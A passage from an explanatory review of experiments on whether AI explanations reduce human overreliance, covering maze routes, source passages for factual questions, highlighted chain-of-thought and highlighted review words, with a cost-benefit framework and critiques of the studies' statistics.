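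They state this cost-benefit framework in words, but it is easy to write as an inequality. Let $a$ be the AI system's accuracy, $h$ the person's accuracy alone, $V$ the reward for a right answer, $c_v$ the cost of checking one suggestion and $c_s$ the cost of solving one maze. Someone who always relies earns $aV$ on average, with no effort. Someone who checks every suggestion perfectly, and solves the maze whenever the check fails, earns

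$$[a + (1-a)h]\,V - c_v - (1-a)c_s,$$

where the bracket is the accuracy of a pair with a perfect check. Checking therefore beats relying when

$$(1-a)hV > c_v + (1-a)c_s.$$

The left side is the reward for correcting wrong suggestions. The right side is the effort of checking every maze plus the effort of solving those where the suggestion fails the check.

Suppose $a = 0.8$ and $h = 0.835$, as in the experiments, with a reward of 50 cents and an invented solving cost of 20 cents' worth of effort. The left side is then 8.35 cents, and the solving term on the right is 4 cents, so checking is worthwhile if it costs less than 4.35 cents. If the reward falls to 1 cent, the left side shrinks to 0.17 cents, and checking and then solving would not be worthwhile even if checking were free.

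The inequality also shows why an explanation might help more on a hard task. A larger maze raises $c_s$, which by itself makes checking less attractive, because rejecting a suggestion leaves a longer search. But size mainly affects people who aren't shown a route, since they have to solve the maze to check a suggestion. On a small maze this takes so little effort that they do it and catch the errors. On a large one many give up and accept the suggestion, so there is more overreliance for a drawn route to reduce.

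A later formal model, *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), includes the same two kinds of effort, checking the work and redoing it when a check finds an error. It also lets checks vary in depth, from a quick look that catches the obvious errors to recomputing the answer or consulting an expert, with deeper checks taking more effort. The maze is unusual because a quick look at the drawn route is a complete check.

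### What each experiment found

Four of the five experiments measured whether a worker accepted a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not name the scale of their estimates, but it is almost certainly log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of acceptance, because each decision was either an acceptance or a rejection. One interval also reaches 153.76, which is impossible for a difference in percentage points. On that scale, an estimate of 1.74 means the odds fell by a factor of about 5.7. A person who would have accepted half of the wrong suggestions would accept about 15% instead.

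In the table below, a positive estimate means that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the first condition than in the second. The intervals are 95% credible intervals, so under the model each has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Comparison | Maze | Estimate (log-odds) | Interval | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn route vs suggestion only | 10×10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 | 1.2 |
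| Drawn route vs suggestion only | 25×25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 | 2.5 |
| Drawn route vs suggestion only | 50×50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 | 5.7 |
| Drawn route vs written route | 25×25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 | 5.1 |
| Drawn route vs written route | 50×50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 | 5.1 |
| Route that stops at the wall vs suggestion only | 50×50 | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.36 | 28 |
| Route that stops at the wall vs full drawn route | 50×50 | 1.48 | −0.49 to 3.60 | 4.4 |
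| Bonus of 50 cents vs 1 cent | 50×50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 | 2.5 |
| Drawn route vs suggestion only, with bonuses | 50×50 | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 | 11.8 |

The first experiment had 340 workers, half with a drawn route and half without. Within each half, some did 30 small and medium mazes, six of them with wrong suggestions, and the others did 15 large ones. Without a route, people accepted far more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones, a difference of 3.97. The drawn route clearly reduced overreliance only on the large mazes, where it also raised accuracy. Before collecting the data, Vasconcelos and colleagues had registered a prediction that it would reduce overreliance on medium mazes too, but they did not find this.

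The evidence that explanations help only on hard tasks is weaker than this pattern suggests. The three estimates rise with maze size, but their intervals overlap heavily. The interval for small mazes includes the effect found on large ones, so the experiment could not rule out a similar benefit there. The analysis also included no direct test of whether the effect was bigger on large mazes than on medium ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, sums up the five experiments by saying that explanations reduced overreliance "only when verification required less effort than solving the task independently", but these intervals don't support the word "only".

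**Written routes.** For the second experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 170 more workers and gave them the route in words beside the maze, one word per step, such as "left, left, up, right". These workers accepted more wrong suggestions than those with a drawn route, and at every maze size they did no better than people who saw only the suggestion. The comparison was not randomised, because the workers with drawn routes came from the first experiment and the researchers assigned all the new workers to written routes.

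The third experiment tested how far overreliance could fall when the drawn route revealed the AI's error. In one version the route stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it continued past that point in blue. Nobody who saw the blue version accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong suggestions each. Even if those 45 or so decisions were independent, a true rate of up to about 6% would be compatible with the result. The model's estimates for this group are around 40, with intervals reaching 150, because a rate of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, which the model can't estimate reliably. Vasconcelos and colleagues registered no hypotheses for this experiment and treat it as exploratory.

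In the fourth experiment, 114 workers did large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Overreliance fell with the larger bonus, which fits the role of $V$ in the framework. Half of the workers had drawn routes, which helped again, and by more than before. The estimate for the bonus pools workers with and without routes, so we can't tell whether the money made people inspect the route more carefully or solve more mazes by hand.

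**The price of an explanation.** The fifth experiment measured how many credits 76 workers would give up for a route. Each worker chose repeatedly between a maze with only the suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze with the suggestion and a route, for a smaller payment that began at 50 credits. The payment went up after a worker refused the route and was meant to go down after a worker took it. The price of the route was the number of credits a worker would give up for it at the end. Workers gave up 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on small ones (interval 5 to 29), and 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one (10 to 28). On medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about 2 cents.

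Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this procedure as a search that keeps halving the gap, but the rule they print works differently. Under that rule, someone who always took the route would be offered 50, 25 and then 37.5 credits, and their measured price could never exceed about 67. If the software followed the printed rule, it understated the price for the workers keenest to take the route.

The prices are also less closely related to overreliance than the paper suggests. People paid more for a drawn route on medium mazes than on small ones, yet the first experiment found no clear reduction in overreliance for medium mazes. Someone who would have found the right exit anyway might still buy a route to save effort.

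### What the mazes separate

The drawn and written routes carry the same information, so the difference between the two groups must come from how easily people can use it. Under the theorem of Guo and colleagues, an ideal reasoner gains nothing from either route, because the maze already contains the answer. People can see a wall crossing at a glance on a drawn route, but with the written version they have to keep their place through every step, and may lose it. The written route therefore takes more effort to check and is probably also easier to check wrongly.

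The result also counts against a simple version of the idea that explanations work by making people think. The written route takes more thought to use than the drawn one, yet it produced more overreliance. Motivation matters too, since the bonuses changed what people did while the explanation stayed the same. The cost-benefit framework is consistent with both findings, because people have more reason to check when checking is easier or the reward is larger. Under this framework, cognitive forcing, in which interfaces make people think before they accept an answer, can be read as making it harder to rely on the AI.

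Learning to predict the AI system's errors can't explain the benefit either. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the errors evenly over mazes with long, medium and short solutions, so workers could not learn that the system failed on a particular type. The help had to come from the maze in front of them.

Guo and colleagues argue that the mazes can prove only so much, because verifiability matches usefulness only insofar as an explanation directly reveals the true state of the world. In a maze, a legal route does this by showing which exit is right. But many explanations are only correlated with the truth, and a reader might benefit from them without being able to verify anything. The maze experiments included no explanations of this kind, so they can't show that such explanations would fail.

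Fok and Weld's table lists the mazes as a case of complementary performance, which also goes beyond what the experiments tested. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared workers who saw routes with workers who saw only the suggestion, and no group did the test mazes alone. The claim is probably still true. Anyone who accepted the right suggestions, rejected some broken routes and solved a few of the rejected mazes would beat the system's 80%. People working alone averaged 83.5% over all maze sizes, and they probably scored lower on the large ones.

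### Errors that were always visible

The simulated system always gave a legal route with a right answer and a broken route with a wrong one, and workers could learn this through practice with feedback. In principle, a legal route shows that an exit is right, but a broken route doesn't show that it is wrong. Because broken routes always led to wrong exits in this study, people who rejected every broken route never rejected a right answer, whereas with a real system they sometimes would.

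The measure is also generous because someone who sees the route cross a wall and picks another exit at random counts as not overrelying, although they will be right only a third of the time. With a 1-cent bonus, guessing may be sensible.

To change the blue route's colour at the wall, the software must already have detected that the route breaks the rules there. This is trivial for a maze, but a system that could detect where its own argument failed could withhold the answer or look for another. The 0% result is best read as evidence that people reject answers they know to be wrong, and it offers little evidence about how to give them that knowledge. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* notes that developers have few methods for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do.

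Before the mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues had registered two experiments on questions about Wikipedia text, with the passage containing the system's answer highlighted. Participants had one paragraph to read in the easy version and five in the hard version. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped early, far short of the planned number of participants. They suggest that five paragraphs are easy to skim, and many participants described skimming or searching, at least 7 of 17 in one group and 17 of 57 in another. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it after seeing the results, and then moved to a task more likely to support their framework.

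This points to a weakness in the framework. Nobody measured $c_v$ or $c_s$ separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. When an explanation helps, one can say that checking took little effort, and when it fails, one can say that checking took a lot of effort or that the task was too easy. The price experiment comes closest to an independent measure, and it covered only small and medium mazes. Small design choices also changed the results in pilot tests, including adding a progress bar, naming the AI system or stating its accuracy. And some workers enjoyed the mazes, which would make engaging with them less of an effort than, say, reviewing insurance claims.

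### Hard because it is long, or hard because it is unclear

Anyone can find the exit of a large maze with enough effort. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied tasks that are hard in a different way, where the effort stays about the same but several answers seem plausible. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from five options. A model suggested a profession, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that counted most for and against its choice.

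They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they answered without help. A biography scored 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if their choices were spread evenly over all five. If 60% of people agreed, it scored 0.5. The test included 14 biographies that the model got wrong, with scores from 0.1 to 0.66.

The pattern was the opposite of the one in the mazes. On easy biographies, people who saw highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who did not. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared on the hardest ones. The evidence for the trend is only moderately strong, because it comes from 14 texts and was significant for agreement with the model ($p = 0.039$) but not for accuracy ($p = 0.118$). With or without highlights, people accepted the wrong profession more often than people working unaided chose it.

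Zhang and colleagues think that readers who already know the answer can judge the highlights against it, but unsure readers have nothing to compare them with. In a maze, people can use the rule about walls to test a route without knowing where the exit is. The two experiments are therefore consistent if what matters is whether people have a test they can use without knowing the answer.

They consider their result consistent with Fok and Weld's argument, but it fits only loosely. Someone who finds a biography easy has solved the task by reading it, so highlights can hardly make checking the suggestion less work than solving the task. The cost-benefit framework predicts no effect on easy biographies, and Zhang and colleagues had expected none. Perhaps the highlights exposed a silly reason for the suggestion and so gave people the confidence to keep their own answer. That would be a benefit,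 but a different one from making the suggestion easier to check.

### The nearest of three exits

Fok and Weld predict that when a reader must choose the nearest of three exits, drawing one route will not help but drawing three will. In this task, a wrong answer can have a legal route, a case the five experiments left out. With one route, the reader can confirm that it is legal and count its steps, but that does not prove that the other two exits are further away. The reader still has to search for routes to both, which is most of the original task.

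If the system instead draws the shortest route to every exit, the reader only has to compare three lengths, which both exposes a wrong answer and gives the right one. In the earlier illustrative example, a reader shown one route still has to do about two thirds of the search, which costs about 13 cents, to gain 8.35 cents on average. A reader shown all three routes has nothing left to solve after a failed check, so comparing the lengths correctly gains $(1-a)V$, or 10 cents. Checking is then worthwhile if tracing and comparing the three routes costs less than 10 cents.

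The prediction that three routes will help assumes that the maze has no loops, which Fok and Weld do not discuss. A reader can see that a drawn route is legal. In a maze without loops, there is only one route to each exit, so a legal route must be the shortest and the comparison is conclusive. If the maze has loops, the system might have missed a shortcut to one of the exits, and the reader would again have to trust that it had not.

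An experiment on this maze would distinguish two explanations that the original mazes confound. If a drawn route helps by getting people to engage with the task, a single legal route should reduce overreliance even when it leads to the wrong exit. If it helps only by showing whether the answer is correct, a single route should have no effect, or increase overreliance because it looks sound.

No published experiment appears to have tested the prediction, and no other team appears to have repeated the maze studies. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) comes close to testing part of the prediction. Its explanations compared the AI system's choice with one alternative, and people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as when they saw an explanation of the suggestion alone. The researchers suspect this happened because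 the alternative was even worse whenever the system was wrong, so people chose the better of two poor options. Adding a second route to the maze would fail in the same way if neither route led to the nearest exit.

The other result agrees with Fok and Weld's view that an incomplete route can still help, as in their milder variant, where the system draws 90% of the route. *AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, though less than complete solutions did.

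## Source passages for factual questions

A passage from an encyclopaedia can give the reader new evidence, unlike a route drawn through a maze. Fok and Weld's table includes two results with such passages, both on trivia or encyclopaedia questions, and both count as successes.

The table lists them as written rationales, but in both experiments the helpful text came from existing documents that a search program had found. The other two successful rationales were interactive, so none of the successes was a fixed explanation that a model wrote, the kind chatbots now give by default. Later experiments have directly compared such explanations with source passages.

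### What a passage can prove

Suppose an AI system answers that Neptune has 14 known moons and shows a sentence from Wikipedia with the same number. The answer is then true whenever the sentence is, so

$$\Pr(\text{answer is true}) \ge \Pr(\text{passage is true}).$$

If a source sentence implies the answer, a reader who thinks the sentence is 95% likely to be right should think the answer is at least 95% likely to be right, whatever they think of the AI system. They don't need to know astronomy to see this, and reading one sentence takes less effort than finding the right page. A passage that only covers the same subject and mentions the same names doesn't guarantee that the answer is as likely to be right as the passage.

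The reader also needs some idea of how reliable the passage is. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Each verdict came with two documents. The researchers deliberately withheld the documents' sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants often complained about the missing sources. Some tried to infer a document's quality from its format, its wording and, most often, its use of statistics. Statistics are a poor substitute for knowing who published the text, because anyone can invent them.

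A passage may also support only part of an answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested people on claims such as one that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune. A paragraph about Voyager 2's 1989 flyby shows that one spacecraft went there, but not that no others did. Counts raise the same problem. One participant, given a false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, found a couple of tours in the search results and judged the claim true, although only a complete list would have settled the question.

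Finally, someone may have chosen the passage because it supports the answer. One claim Warren and colleagues used was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy invested in building it. The claim comes from a meme that misrepresents a real text. According to the original, a badly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A reader shown only the part about badly placed windmills would have a genuine quotation supporting a false claim.

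### Quiz players and voice assistants

The earlier of the two successes comes from Quizbowl, a quiz in which the words of each question appear one at a time, with the hardest clues first. A player can interrupt to answer, and gains ten points if right or loses five if wrong. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) gave each player a computer teammate. It searched Wikipedia pages and old quiz questions for the closest match to the words shown so far, and updated its guesses every four words.

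Players could see up to three aids: the computer's ten best guesses with their scores, the influential words highlighted in the question, and snippets from the matching documents. The researchers turned each aid on or off at random for each question. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 quiz enthusiasts and 600 from 30 online workers new to the game. They then estimated how much each aid improved accuracy, accounting for differences between players and between questions.

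Snippets helped the novices most. Enthusiasts gained more from highlights than from any other single aid, and still more from highlights and snippets together. One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. Three enthusiasts who saw a snippet about Thoreau's night in jail named *Civil Disobedience* before half of the question had appeared. Without the snippet, no enthusiast named the essay before 72% of the question had appeared.

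The snippet panel also showed the guess that the snippets supported, while players with every aid turned off got nothing from the computer. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from learning the guess. Feng and Boyd-Graber also did not compare the players' accuracy with the computer's, which is needed to test for complementary performance.

With aids, novices interrupted about as early as enthusiasts but were less accurate, and the researchers concluded that novices trusted the computer too much. Enthusiasts sometimes trusted it too little. One question asked for the author of a book that first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander. The computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed a snippet noting that the preface to Copernicus's book was not by Copernicus himself. Three enthusiasts rejected the guess even though the snippet supported it, and the researchers suspect that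 the word "not" confused them.

The other success concerns questions that people had typed into Google. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, hired 75 online workers for each of seven conditions. Each worker heard or read an AI system's answers to 40 questions and accepted or rejected each one. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. The researchers chose the questions so that the system was right half the time.

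Workers who heard only the answer made the right decision 57.2% of the time. This rose to 68.1% when they also heard the system's confidence, and to 75.6% when they heard the relevant sentence from Wikipedia as well. On a screen, a whole paragraph gave the best result, 77.6%. The same paragraph read aloud gave 70.4%, not significantly better than confidence alone. It took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, and listeners can't go back over a line as readers can. The drawn and written maze routes differed in the same way.

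People who read the paragraph accepted 30% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for those who heard only the confidence score. No group read the confidence score alone, so this comparison also includes any effect of reading rather than listening. González and colleagues found that 60 to 65% of people's mistakes involved a plausible passage that did not answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Anthony of Padua and supplied a sentence describing him as a Portuguese priest and friar. People accepted the answer even though the sentence had nothing to do with adoption.

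Another 30 to 35% of mistakes came from words shared by the question and the passage. Asked how many baseball teams are in the National League, the system answered 30 and quoted a sentence stating that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. The sentence gives the right answer, 15, so readers could have caught the error, but many stopped at the phrase that matched the question.

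The study's design made passages more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers removed questions where the system was right but its passage didn't justify the answer. Among the remaining questions, an unsupported answer was always wrong, just as a broken route always led to the wrong exit in the maze experiments. In practice, a search program will sometimes find an irrelevant passage for a right answer, so someone who rejects every unsupported answer will reject some right ones.

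Calling this result complementary performance is also generous. People did better than the system's 50%, but no group answered the questions without the system, and rejecting a wrong answer counted as a success even though it left the question unanswered.

### Passages compared with a model's account of them

Si and colleagues gave 80 online workers 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. One group of 16 workers saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant. A third group saw a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, and a fourth saw the verdict, the explanation and the paragraphs. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

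Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared giving people selected passages with giving them the whole document. Their 162 participants checked details that an AI system had apparently extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made 30% of the details wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

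The table shows how often people judged correctly when the AI system was right and when it was wrong. The figures for the articles are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. The last column is $d/(d+r)$, where $d$ is again the share of errors caught and $r$ the share of right answers lost. If the AI's accuracy were above this level, these people would score higher by accepting every answer.

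| Task | What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false claims | Claim only | 61% | 49% | 56% |
| True or false claims | Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 72% |
| True or false claims | Model's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% | 73% |
| True or false claims | Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 77% |
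| True or false claims | Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 67% |
| Details from articles | Whole article | 91% | 74% | 89% |
| Details from articles | Three paragraphs | 84% | 81% | 84% |
| Details from articles | Model's explanation | 98% | 41% | 95% |

ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, which is above every break-even figure, so no group reached complementary performance. People who saw its explanation caught fewer of its errors than people who had no help. Overall, they were about as accurate as people who saw the paragraphs (74% against 73%). They took one minute per claim instead of two and a half because they mostly agreed with ChatGPT. Many said its explanations looked convincing, especially if they included quotations, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

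A quotation in a model's explanation is only the model's report of a passage. One of the two-sided cases used the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers by wins. The explanations for "true" and "false" both cited Wikipedia, but the first put him third and the second put him fifth. A reader without the Wikipedia page could only guess which explanation matched it.

People who saw the paragraphs together with the explanation still caught only 43% of the errors, compared with 54% for people who saw the paragraphs alone. They spent as long on each claim, so they probably did read the paragraphs. With 16 people in a group and four or five wrong explanations each, the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, seeing a verdict first may change how people read the evidence for it.

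The results also depended on whether the search had found all the evidence. For 81.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to check the claim. For the rest, ChatGPT's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people with the paragraphs did worse too. Readers can't easily tell when a needed sentence is missing, because the paragraphs look much the same without it.

On the news articles, participants caught 81% of errors with paragraphs and 41% with the model's explanation. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify the answer it was given. The result may therefore overstate how much explanations mislead people who know what they are reading. The model sometimes objected anyway, so some of the 41% may be errors that it pointed out itself.

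People shown paragraphs also rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 2% for people shown explanations. If the AI system had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have scored 92%, the whole-article group 89% and the paragraph group 84%. The researchers suggest that people may reject an answer when the paragraphs are too short to show whether it is right, which would be reasonable.

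Answers that combined several parts of an article were harder to judge than single facts. People with the whole article judged the combined answers significantly more accurately than people with an explanation. They were also slightly more accurate than people with three paragraphs, but that difference was not significant.

The errors were easy to catch if people checked the source. The researchers had asked a model for plausible but wrong answers, and one answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta. People could catch that error by reading any paragraph that mentions Scotland. But errors made by misreading a source, like the 30 baseball teams, come with a passage that seems to support them.

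### When people have to open the source

Many AI systems give links instead of passages, so readers have to open a page and find the right line. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight two-choice questions with help from an AI system that was right half of the time. Most people in a pilot study had got each question wrong. Each response gave an answer alone or added a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both.

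People accepted 78% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 83% when they also saw an explanation, and 68% when they saw links instead of an explanation. With both, they accepted 77%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links. Links also made people more likely to accept right answers.

Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link, and people who had links opened one only about a quarter of the time. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Because people chose whether to click, this gap may partly reflect differences between those who did and those who didn't. People who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant.

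Links may also have influenced participants who didn't open them. Participants told Kim and colleagues that links made an answer more credible and that an answer without any was suspicious. Someone who reasons this way is judging the answer by whether it has links, so a system could mislead them by attaching links to wrong answers.

Some wrong answers could be refuted from their own explanations. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, the AI system answered yes, then gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted those answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Checking for contradictions can expose an error but can't confirm that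 an answer is right, since a consistent explanation can still be false. Here, most people missed or ignored the contradictions.

More people look at source text when it is on the same screen. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the documents opened inside the page, and 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three never opened any. Written explanations made participants less likely to open every document. Among those who got only the verdict and a confidence score, 83% did, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also got an explanation.

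Participants chose to use the AI system's verdict for 73% of the claims it got right and 36% of those it got wrong, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. The researchers take this as a sign that the documents helped people evaluate the verdicts, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. The other option was "do more research", so people could decline a wrong verdict without knowing it was wrong.

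The pilot sessions for this experiment suggest that a source passage may not really be an explanation of the AI's answer. The researchers first asked people whether each claim was true, and people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI system, because they could judge the claim from the evidence. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the system. In the study by Si and colleagues, people who saw only Wikipedia paragraphs, with no verdict, still did much better than people who saw only the claim. In such cases, the system helps by finding the passages. Its answer also helps when it tells the reader what to look for, as "Ulm" does in a long biography of Einstein.

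Most of these experiments barred or discouraged people from searching, so those solving the task alone had to guess. At home, a person without the AI system can open Wikipedia, so a passage saves them only the time it takes to find the page.

### True highlights and wrong answers

The strongest counter-example comes from Highlighted Chain of Thought, a technique designed to make answers easier to check. In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the bird photographs, prompted language models to repeat a question with tags around its key facts, then write out their reasoning with matching tags wherever they used those facts. Software turned the tags into colours, so a reader could trace a statement in the answer back to the matching part of the question.

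The study used 60 right and 60 wrong responses to arithmetic problems and questions about short texts, each in a coloured and a plain version. 63 students judged ten responses each, either all coloured or all plain. They had two minutes per response and could not use scratch paper.

Students with colours took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 for students with plain text. They accepted 84% of the right answers, compared with 79%, but rejected only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72%. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors and the difference on right answers about 0.9, so the evidence that colours hurt on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they helped on right ones.

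Nguyen and colleagues recorded a response as a rejection when a student ran out of time. Students with plain text were slower and probably ran out of time more often, so the scoring may have exaggerated both their advantage on wrong answers and their disadvantage on right ones.

The researchers note that language models are usually right, and estimate that colours would improve students' judgements by an average of about three percentage points across 17 sets of test questions. At the rates they measured, colours beat plain text once the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Above about 78%, though, a student would do even better by accepting every answer without reading it. Most of the estimated gain therefore comes from agreeing more often with an accurate model.

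One of the wrong answers that students accepted shows how every link can be sound while the conclusion is false. Arash has 90 yen toward a music festival that costs 420 yen, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. How much is missing? The model's reasoning goes as follows:

1. The club pays a fifth of 420 yen, which is 84 yen.
2. Arash has 90 yen.
3. The festival costs 420 yen, so Arash is missing 420 − 90 = 330 yen.

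The cost, the club's share and Arash's savings all match the question, and the 84 is correct. But the last step doesn't subtract the club's money, so the right answer is 420 − 84 − 90 = 246 yen, not 330. Tracing the colours back to the question confirms each starting fact but doesn't reveal the missing subtraction. Adding the three amounts would have caught the error, because 84, 90 and 330 yen come to 504, which is more than the festival costs.

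In another case, the question was how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted kicks of 46 and 19 yards and answered two. The right answer is three, because the text also mentions a game-ending kick of 37 yards, which the model did not highlight. Again, the model highlighted only the evidence that supported its answer, although this time the missing evidence was on the same screen.

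These results would refute the claim that an explanation helps whenever people can check it against the input, but not Fok and Weld's claim that it must let people verify the answer. The colours let students verify the model's quotations from the question, but did not make it easier to check its reasoning or whether it had used every relevant fact, and the answer also depended on both.

That defence is circular unless we can tell whether an explanation verifies an answer without looking at whether it helped. We can do this by sorting the wrong responses by type of error before any student sees them. Fok and Weld's argument predicts that a coloured link should help when the model misstates a fact from the question, because the link exposes the mismatch, but not when the model copies the facts correctly and then drops one or miscalculates. The student study does not break down its results this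 way, but it describes four wrong answers that students accepted, and in all four the model had copied the facts correctly.

The argument doesn't explain as easily why students did worse with colours than with the same words in plain text. The colours probably changed where they looked. A student with plain text has to read the whole passage and may come across the third field goal. A student with colours can confirm two matches and stop, having spent less time and feeling that they have checked. A reader can see where a partly drawn route through a maze stops, but nothing in the coloured passage marks the fact the model didn't highlight.

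## Highlighted words in reviews, and how much information an explanation carries

In the experiments with source passages and coloured reasoning, readers could confirm at least some of the facts behind an answer. Highlighted words in a review give them much less to confirm, because whether a review is favourable depends on the whole text, and whether it is honest depends on events outside the text. Results on these two questions seem to conflict. Highlights made no difference when people judged whether reviews were favourable, but raised accuracy by about ten percentage points when they judged whether reviews were fake. Randomly placed highlights also raised accuracy on the second task, by about seven points.

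### Beer, books and law-school questions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a weakness in earlier research. In all eight results it collected where explanations had improved people's accuracy, the AI system alone did better than the person and the system together. In one, people guessing strangers' income bracket were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 75%.

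One of the eight is the Quizbowl study, included because its computer outperformed top players. Fok and Weld, who co-wrote this paper, later counted the same study among their five cases of complementary performance. We can't be sure of either classification without knowing the computer's accuracy on the players' questions.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI system were about equally accurate, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 practice questions for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on the LSAT. The researchers recruited 1,626 people for the main study and analysed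 about 100 for each version of each task.

One group worked alone, and another saw the system's recommendation with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which came in several versions:

- One-sided highlights marked the words that counted most for the recommended label.
- Two-sided highlights also marked, in a second colour, the words that counted most for the other label.
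- Adaptive highlights were one-sided when the system was confident and two-sided when its confidence fell below a threshold of about 89%.
- Hand-made adaptive highlights worked the same way, but one of the researchers had picked out the most convincing phrase for each label.

Highlighted words could not convey a logical argument on the LSAT questions, so people instead read a sentence or two arguing for the recommended answer. The researchers condensed these arguments from a preparation book when the answer was right, and wrote their own in the same style for the wrong options.

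On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when one-sided highlights were added to these. All groups with AI help reached complementary performance on all three tasks, but no version of the explanation did significantly better than the recommendation and confidence score alone. The hand-made highlights did no better than the automatic ones, although on beer 70% of the people who saw them found the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

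The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better than the confidence-score group when the recommendation was right, and worse when it was wrong. If the system is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in accuracy on its right answers is cancelled by a loss of about five points on its wrong ones. People reading beer reviews already agree with most of the right recommendations, so an explanation that makes them agree more often can lower their accuracy on the wrong ones by more than it can raise it on the right ones.

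The exception was book reviews, where one-sided highlights raised accuracy on the system's errors by 5%. Most of those errors were easy to spot, and participants learned the correct answer after every review. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people noticed the errors and came to rely on the system less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants on the book task said they mostly ignored the system, compared with 11% on the LSAT task.

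The confidence score alone could have produced the gain on beer reviews. The system was right on 24 of the 25 reviews it was most confident about, but only 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted the confident recommendations and judged the rest at the 82% accuracy people had without help would get 44 or 45 of the 50 reviews right (about 89%). People probably find the other 25 harder than average, so the close match with the observed score is partly luck, but some participants did describe this strategy. Of the 90 who mentioned using the score, 27% named a threshold below which they tended to distrust the system. Only 17 of the 409 analysed comments described using the explanation to check the system's reasoning.

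### What a highlighted sentence leaves open

One of the book reviews opens with praise and ends negatively. The system wrongly recommended "positive" with 62.7% confidence. The hand-made version highlighted the most positive sentence in one colour and, because confidence was low, the most negative sentence in another.

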